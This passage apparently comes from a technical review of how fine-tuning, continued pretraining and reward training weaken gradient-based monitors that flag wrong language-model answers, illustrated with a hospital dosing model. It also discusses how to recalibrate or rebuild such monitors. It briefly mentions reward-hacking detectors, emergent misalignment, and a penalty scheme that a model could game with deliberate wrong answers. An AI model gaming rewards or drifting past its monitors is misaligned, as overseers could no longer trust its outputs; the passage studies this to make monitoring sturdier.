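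Wang, Shi and colleagues instead kept the known examples, which they identified during training by their low loss, and penalized excess confidence on those examples only. On average, this cut the calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and preserved its task performance. Lower calibration error does not by itself show that the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

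### What happens outside the training domain

Fine-tuning can also change a model's internal features in ways that make some unfamiliar inputs easier to recognize and others harder. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) studied this in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* with RoBERTa, an older language model used mostly to classify text. Their best detectors measured how far a new text's features lay from those of familiar texts. These detectors did not use gradients, and they were designed to recognize unfamiliar texts rather than wrong answers.

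The table gives AUROCs for one such distance. The last column is for models that had further training on unlabeled text from the task before fine-tuning.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Further pretraining, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic task | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.919 |
| Movie reviews from IMDB | Movie-review sentences from another set | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.877 |
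| News on some topics | News on other topics | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.876 |

The pretrained model recognized text from another source almost perfectly. Fine-tuning made it worse at this but much better at detecting new topics within the same source. Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how the model's features are arranged. The pretrained model placed all newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, with the centers of the topics only 1.5 degrees apart on average. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the centers were about 91 degrees apart. Text from other sources had been easy to distinguish from the single cluster, but it now often fell between the new ones.

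Earlier researchers, cited by Uppaal and colleagues, called this kind of change feature distortion and found that it reduces accuracy on unfamiliar data. It also affects gradient monitors. Moving the features changes the last-layer gradient's direction even when the residual stays the same, so a reference direction can become outdated this way too. But the improvement within one source suggests that if the hospital's fine-tuning data covers only some classes of drug, fine-tuning might make questions about the missing classes easier to recognize.

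Fine-tuning can also lower a model's confidence. *What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines models that behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. These models were significantly more uncertain than the originals, but so was a comparison model trained on harmless examples. The paper therefore links the amount of uncertainty to the change of domain rather than to the harmful behavior. If gradients computed against the model's own answers also grew in both cases, their size would not distinguish the misaligned models from the comparison model.

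In the misaligned models, the entropy at one token better predicted the entropy at the next than in the other models, so uncertain tokens tended to come in runs. The paper interprets this as uncertainty about how to behave rather than about wording. It measured only entropy, but the result suggests that a gradient monitor could lose useful information by averaging over a whole answer.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, found a clearer deterioration outside the training domain. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors, then tested it on TruthfulQA and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Accuracy fell by 13.9 percentage points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, got worse by 14.7 points.

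Much of the rise in the Brier score could come from the extra errors alone. If the model always stated 90% confidence, each answer that changed from right to wrong would raise its squared gap from 0.01 to 0.81. With 13.9% of answers changing, the average would rise by about 11 points. The result therefore shows that the model did not lower its stated confidence enough to match its lower accuracy, but not how well that confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

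The damage also depended on the learning-rate schedule. Prashant and colleagues designed one that lowers the rate when the loss is high. With it, the model learned the invented facts equally well, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by only 2.6 points and its Brier score worsened by 9.1. Two models that perform equally well in their domain can therefore differ considerably in reliability outside it.

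### Gradients before and after instruction tuning

In *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, Li, Li and Zhou (2024) compared gradients before and after general fine-tuning, using five pretrained models and the instruction-tuned version of each. They computed the gradient of the loss on supplied answers for 500 examples per task, without updating the models. For each layer, they measured the gradient's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), a measure of its overall size.

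The experiments compared the gradients for correct answers with those for irrelevant ones. For math and commonsense questions with bare answers, shuffling the answers so that every question had a wrong one changed the size of the gradients by less than 1%. For detailed worked solutions, mixing sentences from different solutions made the gradients larger than those for the correct solutions, by about 70% to 80% on one set of math problems and 40% to 50% on a set of commonsense questions. These figures come from Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model.

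The contrast suggests that gradient size depended much more on whether the text was coherent than on whether the answer was correct. On passages from Wikipedia, correct and irrelevant text again gave nearly the same gradients. So for bare answers and factual text, there was little signal for later fine-tuning to destroy, at least in these averages. The gradients may still have differed on questions a model knew well, and larger models might show more of a difference.

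Instruction tuning did not make the models better at distinguishing irrelevant answers from correct ones. It made gradients larger on short worked solutions and on Wikipedia text, especially on rarely read pages. So fine-tuning doesn't always shrink gradients, but this doesn't contradict the first premise, which concerns the training data. Instruction tuning had taught the models a different style, so they likely assigned a lower probability to the supplied text. Several of the tuned models had also had preference training, so supervised fine-tuning may not be the only cause.

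The form of the answer affected gradients much more than instruction tuning did. Bare answers produced far larger gradients than detailed solutions, with large differences between layers. Li, Li and Zhou averaged the loss over tokens, and many tokens in a detailed solution follow predictably from the ones before. If the hospital fine-tunes a model to give only a dose where it used to explain its reasoning, the gradients could grow for this reason even as the model becomes more confident, and the old threshold would then fail because it was too low.

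This study can't answer the main question, because it used supplied answers instead of the models' own, did not report an AUROC for detecting errors, and did not fine-tune on a domain. Other evidence shows that gradients can still be informative after general fine-tuning. Kamat and colleagues tested Grad Detect on eleven instruction-tuned models, and it detected wrong answers well. Because they tested no purely pretrained models, their results can't show whether instruction tuning weakened the signal or strengthened it, as chat training did for GradSafe.

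Prashant and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect smaller gradients on the training data. They prove that, if a network's inputs, parameters and activation slopes stay within fixed limits,

‖∇L‖ ≤ C√L

where L is the loss and C is a constant. Raising a token's probability from 0.7 to 0.98 lowers its loss from 0.36 to 0.02 and this upper limit by a factor of about four. The residual falls 15-fold, so the limit is a loose one. It applies equally to right and wrong targets, so it supports the first premise but not the claim that a monitor's ranking gets worse.

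### Continued pretraining

No one appears to have directly tested a gradient monitor after continued pretraining. Published work on related signals is also sparse, so researchers have to infer the effect from similar cases.

The nearest comparison is in the RoBERTa experiments, where Uppaal and colleagues trained some models for three more epochs to predict hidden words in the task's own text before fine-tuning them. Across nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar text, this extra pretraining lowered the distance-based detector's AUROC by an average of 0.007 compared with fine-tuning alone, and by at most 0.026. These drops are small, but every model in the comparison also went through ordinary fine-tuning, which could have hidden a larger effect.

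In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) followed GPT-2 models through their original training, which uses the same next-token loss as continued pretraining. At first, the models had low confidence and were fairly well calibrated. Later, their confidence rose and their calibration worsened, especially on data unlike the training text. Durai concludes that the last checkpoint is not always the most reliable. The study tracked calibration and related measures of uncertainty, not gradients, and small models trained from scratch may behave differently from a large model adapting to a new field.

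Continued pretraining will probably shrink gradients less than repeated fine-tuning on short answers, because running text is much harder to fit exactly. But a monitor scores answers, and a model trained on hundreds of documents that give the same dose may become very confident about that dose while remaining uncertain about the surrounding wording. The average loss on the new text would not reveal this confidence.

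Continued pretraining can also make thresholds outdated. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (2025) addresses this problem for conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to set a threshold with a chosen error rate. That error rate is guaranteed only if the labeled examples and the new questions come from the same mixture of data. If a tenth of the labeled examples are medical but half of the new questions are, the threshold mostly reflects non-medical questions. The paper's method keeps some examples from each domain, estimates the mixture of domains among the new questions, and resamples the labeled examples to match. A gradient monitor could use the same correction for its threshold, but not for its ranking.

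## What preference and reward training do to confidence and to gradients

The argument's first premise is that training lowers the loss gradients on the training data. This doesn't directly apply to RLHF and RLVR, because they reward the model's own answers instead of giving it answers to fit. Loss gradients computed with the model's own answers as targets therefore shrink only if reward training also makes the model more confident. It usually does, but the effect on error detection is less consistent.

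### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a question, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y)R(y). The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

Reward training follows the policy gradient, which averages the reward times the log-probability gradient over the model's own answers. The log-probability gradient is the negative of the loss gradient computed with the model's own answer as the target. The training update is therefore a weighted sum of the same gradients that an own-answer monitor measures.

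Without the rewards, these gradients cancel, for the same reason that one of Igoe and colleagues' scores should be zero for every input. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged. The constant is usually an estimate of the average reward (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*). The reward minus this constant, called the advantage, is positive for better-than-average answers, which become more probable, and negative for worse ones.

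The cancellation also limits how a monitor can use these gradients. Suppose the hospital's model answers "5 mg" with probability 0.9 and "10 mg" with probability 0.1. At the output scores, the loss gradient is (−0.1, 0.1) for the first answer and (0.9, −0.9) for the second. Weighted by probability, they average to zero. If a monitor averages the gradients of many sampled answers and then measures the length of the average, it measures only sampling noise. It has to measure the gradients of single answers or average their squared lengths. Here the squared lengths are 0.02 and 1.62, and their weighted average is 0.18.

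### When every answer earns the same reward

A common method for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to each question and calculates each advantage from the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Suppose a program checks the doses and all eight sampled answers are right. Every reward is 1, so the mean is also 1 and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that, under the usual convention for a standard deviation of zero, the reward part of the gradient is then zero whatever the model's parameters are. Only a KL penalty, an optional term that discourages drift from an earlier version of the model, can still change the model.

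The gradients of the individual answers may still be large, so the training signal can vanish while the monitoring signal remains. If the model opens its answers with "Give", "Start", "Use" or "The", each with probability 0.25, the residual size at the first token is 1.5 out of a maximum of 2. Similarly, when all eight answers are wrong, the model might have scattered its guesses over many doses. Each answer would then have a large gradient, which would justify an alert, even though training makes no update.

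*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 math problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. Some training methods avoid this. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), one resamples groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, another predicts which questions will produce such groups and skips those questions, and a third calculates advantages from the model's entropy instead.

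*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. For groups of eight, this is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.9 and 8% when p is 0.99. So RLVR largely stops changing the model on questions it has mastered, while supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of an answer the model already gives.

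*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) separates the training signal from the difference between right and wrong answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is the share of answers that are right, and

∇J = J(1 − J)(g₊ − g₋)

where g₊ and g₋ are the average log-probability gradients of right and wrong answers to the question. The factor J(1 − J) falls from 0.25 at J = 0.5 to about 0.01 at J = 0.99, even if the two averages remain far apart.

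The cancellation above also requires J g₊ + (1 − J) g₋ = 0. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the average gradient of its wrong answers is therefore nine times as long as that of its right answers. If it gets the question right 10% of the time, the right answers have the longer average gradient. Among answers to a single question, a long gradient suggests that the answer is unusual for the model, which is a sign of error only when the model is usually right.

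The size of the training gradient is an even worse guide to uncertainty. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured it on 1,000 photographs and found that GRPO's gradients were largest where the model was right about half the time and very small on hard images, where a cross-entropy gradient against the correct label would be largest. For RLHF, where rewards are graded, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the training gradient for a question must be small when rewards hardly vary across the model's answers, whether they are high or low.

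### Why reward training makes models more confident

Suppose the right dose for some type of question is 5 mg in 60% of cases and 10 mg in the rest, and nothing in the question shows which. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives 5 mg a probability of 0.6. Expected reward is highest when the model always answers 5 mg, which earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.52 for answering in proportion to the true frequencies. Moving from the first solution to the second reduces the residual size for "5 mg", measured against the model's own answer, from 0.8 to zero, both in the 60% of cases where the answer is right and in the 40% where it is wrong.

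*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives a more general version of this argument. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is 60% accurate, lowering its confidence would reduce its cross-entropy loss, so training should make that change if it is easy to learn. Maximizing reward provides no such incentive to correct the model's confidence.

Confidence can also rise when a question has several right answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state that every reward-maximizing model puts all its probability on a single right answer. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability between two right answers also earns the maximum reward. But training tends to favor the answer that is already ahead. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) derives the gradient for each output score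 as

Fⱼ(Aⱼ − Φ)

where Fⱼ is the probability of answer j, Aⱼ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and Φ is the total probability of all right answers. If two right answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.2, their gradients are 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16. The leading right answer gains three times as fast as the other, although both earn the same reward.

### How much entropy is lost

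This concentration lowers entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. As the leading answers gained probability, the agent tried fewer alternatives, which concentrated the probability further.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied this effect by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model's entropy was 0.118 after training on about 17,000 math problems, but only 0.024, about a fifth as much, after training on 616 similar problems. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was nearly the same (44.1% with the full set and 45.1% with the smaller one). A model could therefore lose most of its remaining uncertainty with little change in its benchmark scores.

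They also measured entropy on the text of the questions. It fell more on competition math, which resembles the training data, than on unrelated instructions. This supports the worry that signals shrink most in the domain the model was trained on.

Two other papers link these changes to gradients. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that a token's gradient norm over all the model's parameters is roughly proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, like the size of the residual. *GMTS* (2026) found that the log-probability gradient also grows steadily with the entropy at a token. Neither paper compared right and wrong answers, but both indicate that the residual accounts for much of a gradient's length in full-sized language models, not only at the last layer.

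Changes to training can prevent a model's entropy from collapsing. Jin and colleagues added a reward for entropy that switched on whenever the model's entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy then stayed near that level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, rose higher than without the added reward. Letting improbable tokens gain more probability in each update also prevented the collapse.

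### Calibration before and after

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's calibration error was 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, it was 0.074.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested many more models, in over 650 evaluations. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the supervised fine-tuned model was much better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

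Step-by-step reasoning also disturbed calibration. Pretrained models, which had no reward training, were underconfident when they reasoned through math problems. A comparison before and after RLVR therefore has to use the same style of answer, or it will mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of RLVR.

Ma and colleagues kept the style fixed and trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They define confidence as sequence probability, which would be close to zero for a long solution, so these figures are probably averages per token. If so, the average residual size per token fell from about 0.24 to 0.04. The model still got 57.5% of its answers wrong. Its average confidence in those answers must have been at least 0.96, because its confidence in the right ones could not exceed 1.

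The table compares results before and after GRPO, using token probabilities as the confidence score. The first five test sets are math problems answered by a model trained on math, and the last three are code problems answered by a model trained on code.

| Test set | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% → 90.4% | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
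| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 29.2% | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% → 63.9% | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.759 → 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.634 → 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% → 27.8% | 0.458 → 0.386 | 0.659 → 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.802 → 0.821 |

Calibration error fell on seven of the eight sets because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Ma and colleagues base their claim that RLVR severely damages calibration on a different measure, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. On math, that measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

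AUROC, the most important measure for finding errors, fell on four of the five math sets and rose on all three code sets. The paper reports a math average of 0.796 before training, but the five results average 0.776, so the drop to 0.749 is smaller than reported. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, which makes small differences unreliable. For this model, RLVR clearly compressed confidence but did not consistently worsen the ranking.

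Jin and colleagues found that, on math, both right and wrong answers had higher probabilities per token after GRPO, and the gap between them was narrower. They interpret this as the model becoming less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The narrower gap alone doesn't prove that, because the probabilities within each group may also vary less, and they report no AUROC.

RLVR can also change which questions a monitor has to judge. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that after this training, models often attempt far more questions instead of declining them. If the hospital's model used to decline questions about rare drugs and now guesses, its monitor has to catch errors that were absent when the team set the threshold.

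### Lost calibration and lost ranking

Rescaling can repair calibration as long as right and wrong answers still have different confidence scores. *DiCal* (2026), for example, recalibrates post-trained models without changing their parameters. If answers given with 99% confidence are right 80% of the time, and those given with 97% are right 40% of the time, a team can relabel the two levels as 80% and 40%. But if reward training gives all of these answers 99% confidence, relabeling can't separate the two groups.

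Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, using the log-probability the model assigned to the actual outcome as the reward. In a small simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO training led to a prediction of 0.99, the highest allowed, for every event with a true probability above 0.5, and 0.01, the lowest allowed, for the others. Events with a 55% chance and a 95% chance therefore got the same prediction. AUROC for predicting the outcomes was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for methods that kept the predictions calibrated.

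GRPO pushed the model toward overconfidence because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model samples two predictions, 80% and 90%. The bolder prediction scores 0.12 higher if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it doesn't, so it does worse on average (0.8 × 0.12 is less than 0.2 × 0.69). Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size. The bolder prediction then does better on average, because the event happens 80% of the time.

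When Qwen3-4B learned to predict the results of gene experiments, removing the division from ordinary GRPO cut calibration error from 0.292 to 0.036 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72. Some of the damage blamed on reward training therefore comes from a detail of one algorithm. That detail doesn't explain the dosing example above, where always giving the more likely answer earns the most reward.

Ma and colleagues also tried to repair confidence after GRPO by training a small classifier on token-level statistics. On math, its mean AUROC was 0.575, well below the 0.749 from token probabilities alone. They concluded that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representations. But the classifier did not use those representations, and token probabilities alone still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so the low score more likely reflects a poorly fitted classifier.

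### Rewards for stated confidence

Another remedy is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, which uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer stated with 20% confidence earns only −0.04. If the true chance of being right is p, the best c is p, which earns p² on average, so the model still gains by being right more often.

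*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs a limit. Under a logarithmic penalty, which has no limit, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average by honestly stating 50% confidence, but it could earn zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error earns zero.

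*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration with strong accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME 2024 was lower with RLCR (32.8%) than with a GRPO model that was also asked to state its confidence (40.0%), but the difference across all five math sets was less than one point. Their method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately and applies each reward only to its own tokens. On AIME 2024, it reached 41.6% accuracy, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.914, compared with 0.556 for GRPO. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), which trains a model on the gap between its predicted and actual success, also reports gains in accuracy and calibration.

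These methods correct the model's stated confidence, which is not necessarily what a gradient-based monitor measures. DCPO trains the answer tokens on correctness alone, so their probabilities can become as extreme as under ordinary GRPO. The gradient computed against those tokens would then still be small. The hospital could use the stated confidence as a separate signal, but the gradient signal may not have improved along with it.

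### Gradient norms measured during reward training

No published study appears to compare the gradient norms of right and wrong answers before and after RLHF or ordinary RLVR. The closest measurement is in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, VIGOR, needs no answer key. It samples eight answers, computes the gradient norm of each with the answer itself as the target, and gives higher rewards to answers with smaller norms.

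This improved Qwen2.5-7B's average math accuracy from 42.6% to 69.8%, slightly more than training with an answer key did, so small gradients must have been associated with right answers. To check this directly, Wen and colleagues ranked the eight answers to each question by gradient norm during training of the 3-billion-parameter model:

| | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers with the smallest norm | 70.5% | 72.3% |
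| Accuracy of answers with the largest norm | 52.7% | 63.4% |
| Difference | 17.8 points | 8.9 points |

Accuracy fell with each lower rank at both step 10 and step 20 of training, but the difference in accuracy between ranks halved over those ten steps. Using only an answer's rank as its score gives an AUROC of about 0.57 at step 10 and 0.54 at step 20. These figures understate what a monitor could do, because an answer's rank within one question contains no information about which questions are harder.

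Wen and colleagues expected the difference to narrow as accuracy improved, but average accuracy rose by only about four points, so that may not fully explain the narrowing. VIGOR also rewards small norms directly, which pushes wrong answers to have small norms too. The signal might fade more slowly under ordinary RLVR, which doesn't reward small norms. It is also unclear how much of the signal had already been lost by step 10, because there is no measurement from before training.

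VIGOR also shows that longer answers have smaller gradient norms when the loss is averaged over tokens, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. The mean norm was about 180 for answers of 250 tokens and 90 for answers of 1,000. If RLVR teaches a model to reason at greater length, that alone can shrink its gradients. Wen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the norm by the square root of the length. Without this correction, the smaller model learned to write ever longer answers, and its accuracy on grade-school math fell below 1%.

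They suggest that gradient norms are harder to exploit than output confidence because they depend on so many parameters. But using only the output layer's gradient gave nearly the same accuracy, 69.5% compared with 69.8%. As with GradNorm, that gradient contains only information already available from the forward pass. Gradient direction may add more, since in GRIFT, Wang and colleagues' reward-hacking detector, the clusters of gradient directions remained informative through hundreds of steps of RLVR on code.

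## How to build a monitor that survives fine-tuning, and how to check it

A monitor that fails after fine-tuning may need only a new threshold, or it may have lost the information it used to rank answers. These problems need different remedies, and almost all the evidence for those remedies comes from monitors that use output probabilities or activations rather than gradients.

### Resetting the threshold

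The easiest fix is to set a new threshold after every training run. The hospital would keep several hundred drug-dose questions out of the fine-tuning set, let the new model answer them, mark each answer right or wrong, and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. If 400 answers are right and the hospital accepts false alarms on 5% of them, 20 right answers score above the threshold. The true rate then probably lies between 3% and 7%.

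These questions have to be new to the model. If right answers to training questions have residual sizes near 0.02 and right answers to new questions have sizes near 0.16, a threshold set on training questions would flag almost every question the staff ask. The questions also have to come from the hospital's own domain. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperature scaling on one set of questions and found that calibration error was 0.089 higher on average when they applied it to other sets. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between the sets.

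Resetting the threshold can correct for a change in the scale of the scores, but not for a change in their ranking. Small losses in ranking can also reduce detection at a strict threshold more than they reduce the AUROC. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on a model's activations, froze them, and ran them on updated versions of the model. For the monitor of harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell by nearly 9 percentage points.

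### Changing the target or the reference

If the gradient against the model's own answer has become too small to use, a team can compute it against a target that the training did not fit, such as a fixed reply. This still takes one backward pass. The team should first check on held-out questions that the reply remains improbable and that the score varies from question to question. As with Grad Detect, though, the hospital can't use this monitor to determine which of two answers to the same question is wrong.

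A team that compares gradients with a reference direction has to recompute that direction on the fine-tuned model. Duan measured how often a frozen monitor becomes outdated, though with activations instead of gradients. The experiment covered two instruction-tuned models, four monitors and twelve kinds of update. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed is a separate case in the table, for a total of 2,520. The table omits adapters merged into the model's weights, which gave almost the same results as ordinary LoRA.

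| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing parameters at lower precision) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Most of the lost signal was still in the activations. New monitors trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found that an old monitor can be repaired without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old monitor to the mapped activations. In a test of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost performance, but the most fragile monitor, which detects personal information, returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

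Gradients may be harder to realign than activations, because a full gradient has billions of numbers and would need compressing first, while the activations at one layer have a few thousand. Realignment also can't restore a difference that the new gradients no longer contain. Recomputing the reference from labeled examples is safer and takes one backward pass per example. The team can reuse its old questions and answer key, but it has to sort the examples into right and wrong again because the new model will get different questions right. It should leave out the fine-tuning questions, where gradients are unusually small and wrong answers are rare.

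### Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint

Another target is the prediction the model would have made before fine-tuning, taken from the earlier checkpoint. The residual is then the new probabilities minus the old ones. If one answer gains probability and all the others lose it, the residual size is twice the gain. The fine-tuned model is almost certain in each of these invented cases.

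| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Residual size, own answer | Residual size, old prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose the model already knew | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Wrong dose memorized from a typing error | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.56 |
| Right dose of a new drug | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.86 |

The typing error now gets a high score, but the correct dose of the new drug gets an even higher one. Comparing the model with its original separates what it already knew from what fine-tuning taught it, whether or not that material is correct. Jun and No's results with JUMP showed that this comparison is a good way to find taught material. A high score is therefore a reason to check the training record behind an answer before concluding that the answer is wrong.

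Tan and colleagues tested a version of this comparison that uses probabilities. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the pretrained model's average probability for the answer's tokens becomes the confidence score. Over five question sets and three model families, this cut calibration error by 56% on average. The method requires an extra forward pass through the pretrained model, so they also trained a small linear map that estimates the pretrained model's final hidden states from the post-trained model's. On TriviaQA, using the map lowered calibration error from 0.163 to 0.058 for the SFT version of Olmo 2 7B, and from 0.212 to 0.031 for the later RLVR version.

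It is less clear that the comparison improves the ranking. Tan and colleagues show that, at any confidence threshold, the answers their method accepts are more often right. But a method that lowers confidence also accepts fewer answers, which tends to raise accuracy by itself. A fairer test would compare the methods when each accepts the same number of answers.

The main difficulty is handling questions where the two models disagree. Suppose there are two possible doses, and the fine-tuned model gives one a probability of 0.98 while the old model gives it 0.30. Temperature scaling can lower the 0.98 toward 0.5 but never below it, so matching the old model on this question pushes the temperature toward infinity. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that including such questions makes the new model underconfident, because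 the old model's confidence reflects the accuracy of its own answers. They fit the temperature only on questions where the models agree. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, this lowered calibration error from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from temperature scaling with labels.

Leaving out questions on which the models disagree discards a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained and post-trained models chose different answers on a median of 28.9% of medical exam questions and 46.7% of math problems. It keeps these questions but gives them less weight. One factor in the weight is the pretrained model's probability for the post-trained model's answer divided by its probability for its own top answer, so 0.30 against 0.40 gives 0.75. The other is the average of the same ratio in several other pretrained models. On the medical questions, this weighting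 reduced average calibration error from 6.7% to 5.1%.

Both methods fit a single temperature, so they mainly correct the scale. The hospital could still use the ratio to decide which taught answers to check first. The new drug would stay near the top of the list, because no older model would support its dose.

When fine-tuning uses LoRA, switching off the adapter restores the old model, so the hospital needn't store a second copy. The hospital can then compute the gradient in the old model with the new model's answer as the target. That gradient does not shrink as fine-tuning proceeds, since the old model never changes. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) multiplies a dataset's average gradient, entry by entry, by the change in the weights since the original model, and sums the results for each layer. A negative total means that, to a first approximation, the change lowered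 the loss on that data. Using the gradient for a single answer instead could show in which layers training made that answer more probable, though the approximation gets worse as the weight change grows.

The old checkpoint can also help detect questions from outside the domain. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) detect them using the ratio of the probabilities that the pretrained and fine-tuned models assign to each question. The pretrained features that Uppaal and colleagues tested are another option. The hospital could use the old model to screen out questions that aren't about drugs and keep a separate monitor for wrong doses.

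### Disagreement between adapters

A model can be almost certain of a wrong answer that a slightly different training run would not have produced. An ensemble of LoRA adapters looks for such cases. The team trains several adapters from different random starting points on the same frozen model, then measures how much their predictions differ. The usual measure is mutual information:

MI = H(average prediction) − average of H(each adapter's prediction)

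where H is entropy. Suppose one adapter gives "5 mg" a probability of 0.98 and another gives "10 mg" 0.98. The residual size against each adapter's own answer is only 0.04, so a gradient monitor on either one would stay quiet. But their average prediction is split evenly, with an entropy of 0.69, while each adapter's own entropy is 0.10. The mutual information is therefore 0.59. If both adapters gave each dose a probability of 0.5, the average would have the same entropy and the mutual information would be zero, because they would agree that the question is open.

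Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, tested LoRA ensembles on Mistral 7B with commonsense multiple-choice questions. Five adapters gave nearly the same loss on new questions as twenty. Each adapter had 3.4 million trainable parameters, so five add about 0.2% to the model's size. Loss on new questions was lowest at epoch 3, and by epoch 6 the ensemble had become more confident in its mistakes. Almost all of those mistakes still had high mutual information, while most right answers had almost none.

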